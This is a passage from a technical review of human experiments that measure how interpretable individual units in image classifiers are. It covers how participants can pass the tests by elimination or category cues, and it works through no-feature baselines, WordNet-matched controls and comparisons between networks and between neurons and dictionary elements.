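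For each neuron, they took the 15 most activating photographs and had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a detailed caption for each and then summarise what the captions had in common. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, they did the same with the 15 least activating photographs. An image generator then drew new pictures from each summary alone. A program shifted, rotated and resized these pictures to suit the neuron, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

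In V4, the best new picture beat 95% of natural images for 96.1% of neurons, compared with 8.8% for random photographs shifted and resized in the same way. When the threshold was raised to 99% of natural images, the new pictures passed for 84.4% of neurons and the random photographs for none. The results for V1 were nearly as good. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron also worked in V4, where responses fell into the bottom 5% for 97.6% of the neurons tested, but in V1 they did so for only 56.6%.

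The impressive success rate is evidence that single neurons can be described, but it is weaker support for category descriptions in particular. The language model was prompted to prefer concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight", to a word like "eye". The descriptions of V4 neurons combine shape, colour and texture, and those of V1 neurons mostly concern edges, contrast and fineness of detail. Both are closer to descriptions of visual features, such as "scales", than to category names, such as "fish".

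The comparison with random photographs also does not remove the semantic confound. A generated picture of an eye contains a glossy dark sphere whether the prompt mentions the sphere or only the eye, so a category label alone might have passed many of the same tests. Lad and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of description. They also tested the new pictures on the digital twins, not on the animals, and kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, about half of those recorded in V4.

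*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a neuron's response can depend on category. The researchers recorded face cells in three macaques during 1,525 pictures of faces and 1,392 of other objects. They used features taken from AlexNet to work out which changes in an image made each cell fire more. At first the same changes mattered for faces and for objects, as if the cells were only detecting whether a face was present. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells switched within 20 milliseconds to a different code, which helped to tell one face from another. They did not switch for other objects. No fixed list of features describes such a cell, because the features it responds to depend on whether the picture shows a face.

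This supports the category reading for brains more than for the networks in the two-image test. AlexNet's units have one fixed set of preferences by construction. When Shi and colleagues ran the same comparison on these units, the units' preferences for faces agreed with their preferences for objects.

Other neurons appear to respond to category even when appearance is held nearly constant. Kreiman describes an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort synthetic animals that blended gradually from cat to dog. The responses of neurons in the prefrontal cortex depended more on which side of the learned boundary an animal fell than on its appearance, and they changed when the monkeys learned a new boundary.

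### What a fair test holds fixed

The cat and dog experiment works because it pulls category and appearance apart. A fair test of a unit in a vision network has to do the same, either by holding the category fixed while the candidate feature varies, or by varying the category while the feature stays the same. For fish and scales, four kinds of photograph are enough: scaly fish, catfish, snakes and frogs. If a stands for the unit's mean activation for each kind, then

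scale effect = ½ [(a_scaly fish − a_catfish) + (a_snake − a_frog)]

fish effect = ½ [(a_scaly fish − a_snake) + (a_catfish − a_frog)]

Suppose a unit's mean activations are 10 for scaly fish, 2 for catfish, 9 for snakes and 1 for frogs. The scale effect is 8 and the fish effect is 1, so "scales" is the better description. If the values for catfish and snakes are swapped, the effects are swapped too, and "fish" is the better description. A unit with means of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has equal effects of 4.5. It responds strongly only to fish with scales, so neither word alone describes it.

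This check needs suitable photographs, which may be scarce, but no participants. It also covers only the features someone thought to vary, so a unit that appears to respond to fish might still be responding to fins.

Holding the category fixed also requires a way to decide which pictures belong to the same category, and groupings based on a dictionary hierarchy can be counterintuitive. On a WordNet-based similarity scale from 0 to 1, Bardon and colleagues found that "woman" and "butterfly" score 0.57, while "woman" and "face" score only 0.31, because the hierarchy places women and butterflies among living things and faces among body parts.

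Once the experimenter knows what a unit responds to, they can design the human trials to match. For the scale unit, both queries can be fish, one scaly and one smooth, so a participant who has learned only to look for fish will have to guess. The same trial would be an unfair test of the fish unit, because when both queries are fish, the remaining differences in activation come from details such as pose or size, and even a participant who has understood the unit perfectly will score close to 50%.

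A drop in accuracy after an experimenter removes the category cue can therefore mean that participants had been using a shortcut, or that the control removed the correct answer. Accuracy fell sharply under the WordNet control for neurons in the last block of ResNet-50. Both explanations are possible there, because units that truly follow a category are most likely to be in late layers.

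## Measuring how often the test can be passed without seeing the feature

When Borowski and colleagues interviewed participants after the first two-image experiment, a few said that comparing the two panels had given them a crucial clue and let them rule out one of the queries. The researchers called this the "exclusion criterion", and it led them to vary the reference panels in their second experiment.

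### What the minimally activating images added

The second experiment used four displays. Participants saw either one or nine maximally activating images, either alone or opposite an equal number of minimally activating ones. Each of the 23 participants completed 20 trials per display with photographs as references and another 20 with synthetic images, so every accuracy figure rests on 460 answers. The paper states the figures for the smallest and largest displays and plots the other two in a chart:

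| Reference images shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One maximally activating | 73% (± 4) | 64% (± 5) |
| Nine maximally and nine minimally activating | 91% (± 3) | 72% (± 4) |

Accuracy tended to rise with more reference images and when minimally activating ones were added, especially for photographs. It was also higher with photographs than with synthetic images in all four displays.

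Accuracy with photographs is 18 points higher with the largest display than with the smallest. The largest display adds eight maximally activating images as well as nine minimally activating ones, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the minimally activating images contributed. The queries also differed. For displays with one reference image per panel, the researchers needed only two photographs per participant from each end of the ranking, and they chose these from the 40 most extreme. For displays with nine reference images per panel, the maximally activating query came from ranks 91 to 110. The single-image trials therefore had the more extreme query, which if anything should have made them easier.

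A gain from the minimally activating images could have two explanations. Suppose the maximally activating panel shows fish in blue water. That panel alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the fish or the water. If the other panel shows empty swimming pools, the participant can rule out water and has learned something about the unit that will help with any later query. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which negative examples improved people's understanding of a dataset in this way. But if the other panel shows monkeys, it may only let the participant answer by elimination. In the accuracy model introduced earlier, the minimally activating images could raise accuracy by increasing either q, the chance of seeing the feature, or s, the chance that a cue settles the trial without it.

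Either elimination or better understanding could explain why the gain was larger for photographs (18 points) than for synthetic images (8 points). Elimination would produce this difference because a photograph of a monkey looks more like other photographs of monkeys than like a synthetic pattern. Better understanding would also produce it if photographs are clearer examples and people learn more from each additional one.

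The researchers' notes on individual feature maps from their first experiment are just as ambiguous. All ten participants were right on the easiest maps with both kinds of reference image, and the researchers observed that these maps seemed to correspond to clear object parts or shapes. Their examples are contrasts: dogs versus humans, food versus cats, round versus edgy. "Food versus cats" describes the difference between two panels, so a participant who notices it can get the same score by looking for food or by rejecting the cat.

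After the experiments, three participants stressed that the minimally activating images had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues suggested that future studies aiming for peak performance might use both panels. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks using both panels, with nine images in each, so their scores include any benefit from answering by elimination.

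### Replacing the maximally activating panel

To measure elimination separately, an experimenter has to remove the information about what activates the unit and keep the minimally activating panel. Colin and colleagues did this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* for two of the networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and combines information across all of them, instead of passing small filters over the image.

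Each trial had two versions. The original version had the usual panels. The altered version replaced the maximally activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. Such images carry little or no information about what excites the unit. If the test measured only how well people understand the unit, participants should have been right half the time in the altered version.

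| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both accuracies are above chance, and they serve as the no-feature baselines for the two networks. They are the best evidence so far that people can pass some trials without seeing the maximally activating images. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw neither panel scored close to 50%, which suggests that the extra correct answers come from the minimally activating panel rather than the queries. This comparison is indirect because the earlier experiment used Inception V1.

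The ResNet-50 result is much more secure than the ViT-B/32 result. The confidence intervals come from a binomial test, which treats every trial as independent. But each participant answered 40 trials, and elimination probably works far better on some units than on others, so the true uncertainty is larger. If this clustering by participant and unit multiplied the variance by about 2.5, which is quite possible, the ViT-B/32 result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. For ResNet-50, the variance would have to be about 26 times as large.

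The accuracy model translates these baselines into a rate of elimination. With no feature to see, q is zero, and the baseline b equals (1 + s)/2. Hence

s = 2b − 1

By this calculation, elimination decided roughly 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and 7% for ViT-B/32. These are net rates, because a misleading panel would cancel some of the successes.

An average of 60% can arise in very different ways. Participants might eliminate successfully on every trial for a fifth of the units and guess on the rest, or they might eliminate successfully on one trial in five for every unit and guess on the other trials. An experimenter could find and drop the affected units in the first case, but in the second, every unit's score would be a little too high.

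The altered trials may also have changed how people behave. In the 2023 study, participants received feedback after each trial. If the control also gave feedback, participants could have learned within a few trials that only the minimally activating panel was useful, and then used elimination more often than people normally do. But they could also have used it less than usual, because the task is to find the query that goes with the maximally activating panel. A participant who keeps looking for a resemblance to that panel's nine unremarkable images may choose the wrong query, even when the minimally activating panel would have revealed the answer.

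### What the extra correct answers consist of

The control does not measure category matching, which requires the maximally activating panel. Category could therefore contribute considerably more than 10 points in total to ordinary scores for ResNet-50.

The baseline also does not separate elimination by semantic category from elimination by other cues. Borowski and colleagues' participants reported relying on colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. Rejecting a query for its colour counts towards the 60% just as recognising corn does, so the control does not show how much of the excess over 50% comes from a semantic confound.

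*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* describes an automated version of the test that could be adapted to separate these cues. A program takes the participant's place and chooses the query that most resembles any one of the nine maximally activating images. The researchers ran it with three measures of resemblance: average colour, perceptual similarity computed by another network, and whether two images have the same class label. The program could instead compare the queries with the minimally activating images and reject the closer one. Its accuracy with colour alone, and then with labels alone, would show how much information each cue provides, but not which cue people use.

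Some of the extra correct answers may reflect real understanding of the unit, because images from the middle of the ranking are less informative than those at the top but can still show something about the feature. Suppose a unit responds to brightness. Its minimally activating panel is dark and the mid-ranked panel is moderately bright, so a participant could notice the difference, extrapolate from it, and choose the brightest query. That participant has worked out what the unit responds to, but the answer counts toward the no-feature baseline. This problem is probably greatest for simple features, which vary by degree across almost all photographs. Participants probably could not infer from corn and nine assorted pictures that a unit responds to fish scales.

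### Whether the two networks change places

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues wrote that this ranking reverses when each model is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23% above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27% above.

These differences are in percentage points, and the 27 is slightly too high. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues gave the ViT-B/32 baseline as 53%, and 80 minus 53 is 27. With the more precise baseline of 53.6%, the difference is 26.4 points. ViT-B/32 is still ahead by this method, but the method is questionable.

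Subtracting the baseline takes the same number of points off a network's score however well people understand its units. But elimination can't improve the score on trials where the participant sees the feature, because they would have answered correctly anyway. If participants understood every unit in both networks perfectly and scored 100% on each, subtracting the baselines would leave ResNet-50 with 40 points and ViT-B/32 with 46.4, making ViT-B/32 look easier to understand.

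The accuracy model leads to a different correction. If A is the ordinary score, then A = q + (1 − q)b, because participants who miss the feature succeed at the baseline rate. Solving for q gives

q = (A − b) / (1 − b)

This is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32. By this measure, participants saw the feature about equally often in both networks, and the reversal becomes a near tie.

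This correction rests on assumptions too. It treats seeing the feature as all or nothing, and it assumes that elimination works equally often whether people see the feature or miss it. Nobody has tested the second assumption, and the ranking depends on it. If elimination were possible only when participants saw the feature anyway, it would add nothing to the score, and q would equal 2A − 1. If it were possible only when they missed the feature, every successful elimination would add to the score, and q would equal 2(A − b).

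| Trials on which elimination is possible | Feature seen, ResNet-50 | Feature seen, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where participants see the feature | 66% | 60% |
| Equally common whether or not they see it | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Only those where participants miss the feature | 46% | 52.8% |

The last row is twice the result of subtracting the baseline, so subtraction gives the right order if people never see the feature on trials they could also solve by elimination. That seems unlikely, because a panel of corn does not make the opposite panel harder to read. People could even see the feature more often on those trials, if units with one recognisable kind of image at the bottom of their ranking tend to have one at the top as well. ResNet-50 would then keep part of its lead.

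A − b does measure the narrower quantity defined earlier as explanation utility, if the maximally activating panel counts as the explanation and participants see the minimally activating panel either way. It is then how much the maximally activating panel improves their predictions. By this measure, the panel helps slightly more for ViT-B/32. This does not mean that people understand ViT-B/32's units better, because their predictions had more room to improve.

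All of these estimates also count category matching as seeing the feature. A participant who picks the fish because it is a fish raises A and leaves b unchanged. If category matching is more common for one network than for the other, the true order of the two networks could differ from the order in every row of the table.

Sampling error alone casts doubt on the reversal. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a later version of *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) read the 2023 score for ResNet-50 off a chart as 83.0%, with a margin of error of 2.0 points. If the ViT-B/32 score has a similar margin, its 3.4-point lead after subtraction has a margin of about 4 points, and the 0.6-point difference between the networks under the other correction has a margin of about 7.

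The scores and the baselines also come from different participants. Colin and colleagues ran the original version of the trials in their control experiment but used the 2023 scores to compare the networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* shows how much this might matter. In that paper, Colin and colleagues repeated the two-image test on ResNet-50 neurons with people recruited through the online platform Prolific, whereas the 2023 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Accuracy in the repeat was 78.8%, with a margin of 1.5 points. The researchers regarded this as a successful replication, which is reasonable given that the units were not exactly the same. But the two runs differ by 4.2 points, more than the 3 points between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in 2023. Replacing 83% with 78.8% in the calculation lowers the estimate for ResNet-50 from 57.5% to 47%.

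The evidence undermines the original ranking of the two networks, though it does not establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. The baselines differ by 6.4 points, about twice the difference between the scores, so ResNet-50's 3-point lead could easily come from elimination alone. Zimmermann and colleagues had themselves given that lead little weight, because they considered only differences of at least 10 points practically relevant. Colin and colleagues concluded more generally that raw scores are not comparable across architectures, and proposed protocols without a second query to reject. Comparing one convolutional network with one transformer is enough to show that baselines can differ, but not to predict the baselines of the other seven networks in the 2023 study.

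## Matching images by category with WordNet

A no-feature baseline shows how much shortcuts inflate a network's average score, but it does not remove them from individual trials. Another approach is to build trials in which the category shortcut fails, for example by showing fish in both panels so that recognising a fish doesn't help. Colin and colleagues built such trials for ResNet-50 and described them in their 2024 preprint, *Local vs distributed representations*. They published a revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

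### The search for matching images

The WordNet control leaves the maximally activating images alone and changes the minimally activating ones. In the uncontrolled test, the minimally activating panel comes from the 20 photographs that activate the unit least, whatever they show. In the controlled test, a program looks further up the ranking for photographs with the right labels:

1. Rank the 50,000 validation photographs by the unit's activation, and set aside the 400 that activate it least.
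2. Take the maximally activating images for a trial and read off their ImageNet labels.
3. Search the 400 for a set of images with the same labels. This is level 0.
4. If the 400 do not contain such a set, replace each label with the WordNet entry directly above it and search again. This is level 1.
5. If necessary, move up again to level 2 and then to level 3, which makes four searches at most.
6. If the search at level 3 also fails, drop the unit. This happened to one unit, which the researchers removed from the whole experiment.

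Suppose that all the maximally activating images for some unit are goldfish. In WordNet, the entry above goldfish is cyprinid, the carp family, and the search widens like this:

| Level | WordNet entry | ImageNet classes it covers | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goldfish | Goldfish | 50 |
| 1 | Cyprinid | Goldfish, tench | 100 |
| 2 | Cypriniform fish | Goldfish, tench | 100 |
| 3 | Soft-finned fish | Goldfish, tench, eel, coho salmon | 200 |

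At level 0, both panels show goldfish, and the participant has to find some other difference between them, such as the direction the fish face. At level 1, the minimally activating panel may contain only tench, which are greenish-brown. Many of ImageNet's tench photographs also show an angler holding the fish, so one panel could be full of aquariums and the other full of people. Level 2 adds no photographs, because ImageNet has no other class in that group. By level 3, the participant may see goldfish in one panel and eels and salmon in the other.

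From level 1 upwards, the control no longer guarantees that the two panels share a single class. Recognizing "fish" still doesn't help a participant choose between the queries, but a participant who recognizes "goldfish" can choose the goldfish query without noticing anything else about it.

### Nine images or ten

The two versions of the paper give different numbers of matching images. In the preprint, the program searches for ten minimally activating images with the same distribution of labels as the maximally activating ones. The 2026 version mentions a set of nine, which would fill the reference panel but leave no image for the query. The preprint's description of its catch trials confirms that ordinary trials used ten maximally activating images, nine for the panel and one for the query, so a matched set of ten would also cover the minimally activating query.

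The difference matters because matching the panels does little good unless the queries are matched too. If both panels show goldfish, and the queries are a goldfish and a dog, the participant will pick the goldfish because the dog resembles nothing in either panel. The participant can then still answer from category alone. Both versions of the paper illustrate the controlled test with trials for the same three neurons, so probably only the description changed, not the procedure. If so, the preprint's fuller description is the more reliable one, and the control covered the queries too.

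Even when two sets of ten images match perfectly by category, their queries can come from different categories. For example, if each set has five goldfish and five tench, the maximally activating query could be a goldfish and the other query a tench. The maximally activating panel would then have four goldfish and five tench, and the other panel would have five goldfish and four tench. Someone who matched queries to panels by counting species would wrongly choose the tench. Few participants will count that carefully, but any cue that remains in such a trial favors the wrong query.

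### How often an exact match is possible

The bottom 400 photographs are only 0.8% of the validation set. If a unit's ranking were unrelated to category, each class of 50 would have an average of 0.4 photographs among them and about a 33% chance of having at least one. If the ten maximally activating images came from ten different classes, the chance of finding all ten labels among the bottom 400 would be about one in 60,000. An exact match is therefore very unlikely even for a unit that ignores category, so most trials must have relied on broader WordNet entries.

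A set that comes from a single class is harder still to match. Ten goldfish images need ten images of soft-finned fish to match them at level 3, but a ranking that ignored category would put only 1.6 such images in the bottom 400 on average. A unit that responds strongly to goldfish would probably put even fewer there, because other fish share many visual features with goldfish.

By this arithmetic, it is surprising that only one unit failed. Perhaps few of the units had maximally activating images from a single small branch of WordNet. The search would also succeed far more often if the program could try several sets from the 150 most activating photographs and keep one it could match. The control would then change the maximally activating panel too, slightly favouring images whose labels are common at the bottom of the ranking.

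### Neurons and dictionary elements

Colin and colleagues developed the control while studying a different question, whether people find dictionary elements easier to interpret than neurons. They started from 80 ResNet-50 units, spread over 43 layers, that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested in 2023. Their factorisation method works only with non-negative numbers, so they replaced each neuron from a convolutional layer with its counterpart in the following batch normalization layer, whose negative outputs the network sets to zero.

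For each neuron, they derived a dictionary element to compare it with. The method, CRAFT, factorises the table A of the layer's activations, which has one row per image and one column per neuron:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with every entry of Z and D at least zero

Each column of D is a dictionary element that lists how much every neuron contributes to it, and Z lists how much of each element is present in each image. Because no entry is negative, elements can only add to one another, not cancel out, and most entries tend to be close to zero. Suppose a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. One element might combine this neuron with others that respond to fur and whiskers, while a second might combine it with neurons that respond to headlights. The images that most activate the first element would then all show cats.

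Colin and colleagues computed a separate dictionary of ten elements for each neuron. They expected ten to be more than the number of patterns that any neuron mixes, with the spare elements absorbing noise. They then had to choose one of the ten for the test, and they considered three ways of doing so:

- A random choice could land on an element that captured only noise, which would be unfair to the dictionary.
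- Choosing the element that mattered most to the network's predictions would be unfair to the neurons, since nobody had chosen those for their importance.
- Choosing the element that was active most often seemed to favour neither side, and this was the rule they adopted.

In the preprint, the researchers picked the element that was most often the strongest of the ten across a set of 300 images. They also tried this rule on all 2,900 images they had gathered for each neuron, the 2,500 most activating and the 400 least activating. With elements chosen using all 2,900 images, participants scored 81% (± 1.4), which was not significantly different from their score for neurons (β = −0.34, SE = 0.25, p = 0.164). The researchers reported this result but kept the 300-image version after further analysis of both. The comparison shows that the size of the dictionary's advantage depends on which element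 represents each neuron.

To check that the elements mattered to the network, they also measured how sensitive its output was to small changes in each element and each neuron, across the 300 images that most activated that element or neuron. In ResNet-50, the average difference between elements and neurons was 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.0018, and was not significant (p = 0.36). The dictionary elements therefore gave easier panels without being features the network hardly uses.

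A neuron and its dictionary element have different maximally activating images, so they have different labels to match. The search might find a match at level 1 for one and only at level 3 for the other. When the control changes the gap between neurons and dictionary elements, part of the change could be because the control worked better for one group than for the other.

### Accuracy with and without the control

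Experiment I used no control, and Experiment II repeated it with the WordNet control. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and showed each person either neurons or dictionary elements. After nine practice trials, each participant completed 40 trials, each for a different unit. The analysis includes only people who passed at least five practice trials and four of the five catch trials, and who finished in a normal length of time. That left 133 participants in Experiment I and 130 in Experiment II, or about 33 answers per unit in each condition.

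| Condition | Experiment I (no control) | Experiment II (WordNet control) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 78.8% (± 1.5) | 76.2% (± 1.6) | −2.6 |
| Dictionary elements | 83.5% (± 1.4) | 85.1% (± 1.4) | +1.6 |
| Gap | 4.7 points | 8.9 points | +4.2 |

Participants were more accurate with dictionary elements in both experiments. A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks participants by accuracy and compares the ranks in the two conditions, gave z = 3.12 for Experiment I and z = 4.83 for Experiment II. The paper reports p < 0.001 for both. The first p-value must be one-sided, since the two-sided value would be about 0.002, but the conclusion is the same either way.

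The changes between the experiments are less certain than they look in the table. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and they are as wide as they would be if the roughly 2,600 answers in each cell were all independent. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If the margins were right, the gaps between neurons and dictionary elements would correspond to z-values of about 4.5 and 8.2, well above those from the Mann-Whitney tests. Margins about one and a half times as wide would fit those tests better. With those wider margins, accuracy for neurons fell by 2.6 points, plus or minus about 3, and the gap widened by 4.2 points, plus or minus about 4. The overall averages therefore suggest that the control had an effect but don't establish it.

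Accuracy fell about half as much as the no-feature baseline predicts. In a separate experiment, Colin and colleagues found that participants scored 60% on ResNet-50 without seeing the maximally activating images. With that baseline, the accuracy model introduced earlier implies that participants in Experiment I saw the feature in 47% of the neuron trials. If the control had removed every shortcut and changed nothing else, accuracy would have dropped to 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 73.5%, but it dropped only to 76.2%. Part of this gap is expected, because the baseline includes elimination by colour and texture, which WordNet labels do not control.

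Another possible reason is that the control helps people see the feature. A participant comparing nine scaly fish with dogs has dozens of differences to choose from, but the scales stand out when the minimally activating panel shows smooth fish instead. The control may therefore raise q, the chance of seeing the feature, while lowering s, the chance that a cue settles the trial. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.3, accuracy is 82.5%. If the control removed the cue altogether and raised q to 0.65, accuracy would still be 82.5%. An unchanged score under the control therefore doesn't prove that the original trials were free of shortcuts. The same mechanism could explain the slight rise in accuracy for dictionary elements, though it is small enough to be chance.

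### The last block of the network

The change was much larger than average in layer 4, the last of ResNet-50's four blocks, where class selectivity is usually highest. Accuracy for neurons there fell markedly under the control, and the gap between dictionary elements and neurons grew from 8.2 points in Experiment I to 17.1 points in Experiment II.

The gap was similar in a further experiment in the preprint, which kept the WordNet control but replaced four of the nine photographs in each panel with synthetic images. The gap in layer 4 was 18.9 points, and accuracy for the deepest neurons was 68.3%, down from 80.2% in Experiment I. These figures imply that accuracy for dictionary elements in layer 4 was about 88% without the control and 87% in this later experiment, so the gap widened almost entirely because accuracy fell for neurons. Some of that fall was due to the synthetic images, because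 participants did worse with them than in Experiment II, especially for deeper layers (β = −0.63, SE = 0.19, p < 0.001). Still, the gap in layer 4 was about twice as large in both experiments with the control as in the one without it.

We would expect this pattern if elimination had been raising neurons' scores. A category cue raises scores most for the units that people understand least, so removing it should lower scores more for neurons than for the clearer dictionary elements. The control should make trials like the one with the monkeys harder.

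In Experiment II, accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth (r = 0.35, p = 0.001), while accuracy for neurons hardly varied (r = 0.09, p = 0.4). This favours elimination as the explanation for the neurons' fall in accuracy. The competing explanation is that the control removed the correct answer from units that really do follow a category. If that were the main cause, the control should also have lowered accuracy for dictionary elements in the late layers, since many of those presumably follow categories too.

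It does not settle the matter, because the control may have failed for the dictionary elements that follow a category most closely. If a goldfish element were matched at level 3 against eels and salmon, participants would still have most of the category cue and would still score well. Telling these explanations apart would require layer 4 accuracy broken down by both condition and WordNet level.

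### The direct test

The preprint contains one statistical test of the control itself, which the 2026 version leaves out. It uses a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between individual participants and units. The control variable has four values: no control, and levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 0 is absent, probably because so few sets of images have an exact match in the bottom 400.

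The fall in layer 4 suggests that the control mattered more for some kinds of unit than for others. The estimate of this interaction in the model was negative but not significant (β = −0.46, SE = 0.30, p = 0.13).

The researchers also compared the model with a simpler one that had no interaction, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities estimated in the model, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the observed answers. A lower AIC is better, so extra terms are worth including only if they improve the fit enough. The simpler model had an AIC of 9,116, and the model with the interaction had 9,120. Adding one term can raise the AIC by at most 2, because it cannot make the fit worse. The difference of 4 therefore means that the interaction added at least two terms, and the coefficient of −0.46 is probably one of several.

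This null result does not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −1.05 to 0.13. Coefficients for right-or-wrong answers are normally on the log-odds scale, where the estimate of −0.46 would lower an accuracy of 80% to about 72%, and the ends of the interval would correspond to about 58% and 82%. A substantial improvement is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with both no effect and a fall of 20 points. The AIC comparison has the same limitation, because it shows only that the extra terms did not improve the model's predictions enough to justify including them with this amount of data.

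The test is weaker still because units were not assigned to levels at random. A unit reaches level 3 because its maximally activating images have few relatives in the bottom 400, which is most likely when the unit is strongly class-selective. The units with the strongest category cue therefore tend to get the loosest match. A comparison between levels mixes the effect of the match with differences between the units, and these could easily cancel out. The search also probably spreads the trials unevenly over the levels, and a level with few trials contributes little information even if the experiment has many trials in total.

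The comparison with "no control" also has a problem, because the trials without the control come from Experiment I and those with it from Experiment II, which had different participants and different minimally activating images. A more sensitive experiment would show every participant some units with the control and some without, chosen at random, so that differences between people would largely cancel.

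### Why the match is only partial

Strongly class-selective units most need the control but have the fewest suitable images. For example, about 6% of the Monarch photographs that Gale and colleagues examined did not activate their Monarch unit at all. At that rate, the 50 Monarch photographs in the validation set would include only about three that do not activate the unit, and a trial needs nine or ten.

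The few low-ranked images with a matching label are also likely to be unusual. If a unit responds strongly to typical goldfish, a goldfish photograph in the bottom 0.8% of its ranking may show a fish that is tiny, half hidden or badly lit. The labels match, but a participant sees nine clear goldfish on one side and nine puzzling pictures on the other. Matching labels also doesn't control for differences in backgrounds, people or other objects.

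WordNet also groups things by meaning, not appearance. Anemone fish, the orange fish with white bands, look more like goldfish than eels do. But WordNet puts goldfish and eels under soft-finned fishes and anemone fish under spiny-finned fishes. The search stops one level below teleost fish, where the two branches join, so it can match a goldfish with an eel but never with an anemone fish. A control for visual resemblance would choose the anemone fish over the eel. The hierarchy also differs from people's own categories in places, as it did for "woman" and "butterfly" in the study of face neurons.

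A fixed number of steps up the hierarchy can change the category much more in some places than in others. Three steps up from golden retriever lead through retriever and sporting dog to hunting dog, which covers about 60 ImageNet classes and 3,000 validation photographs. A ranking that ignored category would put about 24 of these photographs in the bottom 400, compared with 1.6 photographs of soft-finned fish. Dog units should therefore be easy to match, and the result should be fairly convincing, since most people see a panel of assorted hunting dogs as dogs. For sports cars, three steps lead to self-propelled vehicle, which also includes trams and steam locomotives. A participant could easily tell a panel of those from a panel of sports cars, so a "level 3" match can leave the category cue almost intact for a sports car unit even if it removes the cue for a dog unit.

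The control also makes the minimally activating images less extreme, because they come from the bottom 400 photographs in the validation set instead of the bottom 20 (0.04%). If photographs higher up that range contain traces of the visual feature, the two panels will differ less and the task will be harder for reasons unrelated to category. This could explain part of the fall for neurons in layer 4. Drawing the minimally activating images at random from the bottom 400, ignoring labels, would isolate this effect.

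For some late units, though, the larger pool may make no difference. The network sets negative values to zero after the layers in this study. If the researchers ranked photographs by the values after that step, a unit that responds to very little could have a value of exactly zero for many hundreds of photographs, and the bottom 20 would be no more extreme than the rest of the 400.

Colin and colleagues describe the control as "an initial attempt to mitigate this confound". After informally inspecting the trials, they judged it only partly successful and left further refinement to future research. An experimenter could test the control directly by replacing the maximally activating panel in the controlled trials with images from the middle of the ranking, then measuring the no-feature baseline again. If ResNet-50's baseline stayed near 60%, then matching labels would have done little to prevent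 elimination. If it fell close to 50%, elimination would no longer be a concern, although participants could still choose a goldfish over an eel because it is a goldfish.

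## What the bias does to comparisons between models and to automated scores

Category cues probably do not raise every network's score equally, since the no-feature baselines of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by 6.4 points. The cues could therefore change how networks rank as well as inflate their scores. This matters most for the 2023 study in which Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks and concluded that larger networks and larger training sets do not make units easier to interpret.

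### Nine networks with similar scores

The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional design with 89 million. The others were ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ViT-B/32, a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to cause errors, and the CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, which were trained to match 400 million web images with their captions.

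For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, picking a layer first and then a unit within it so that wide layers would not dominate. At least 63 crowd workers per network completed 40 trials each. Every unit received 30 answers, three on each of ten trials. Including the trials with synthetic reference images and those with harder queries, the study covered 767 units and more than 1,900 people. They gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

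All nine networks scored about 80% when the references were photographs, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Their ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 did slightly worse. The researchers had chosen the number of units to detect a difference of about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

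The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which may have strengthened the category cue. At each end of a unit's ranking, the nine-image panels came from the 180 most extreme photographs and the queries came from the next 20. A class has about 1,200 photographs in the training set, enough to fill all 200 places at one end, but only 50 in the validation set.

### What a baseline for each network could change

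The conclusion that scale brings no practically relevant benefit is fairly safe. Without any shortcut, the study's 10-point threshold for practical relevance corresponds to a 20-point difference in q, the share of trials on which participants see the feature. Suppose two networks both score 80%. The earlier correction, q = (A − b)/(1 − b), gives

b = 50%: q = (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 60%

b = 67%: q = (0.80 − 0.67)/0.33 ≈ 40%

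Baselines would therefore have to differ by about 17 points to hide a difference of that size. The two known baselines differ by 6.4. The other seven could vary more, but they would hide a benefit of scale only if they also fell as networks or training sets grew. If the baseline is subtracted from the score instead, a 10-point difference between baselines would be enough.

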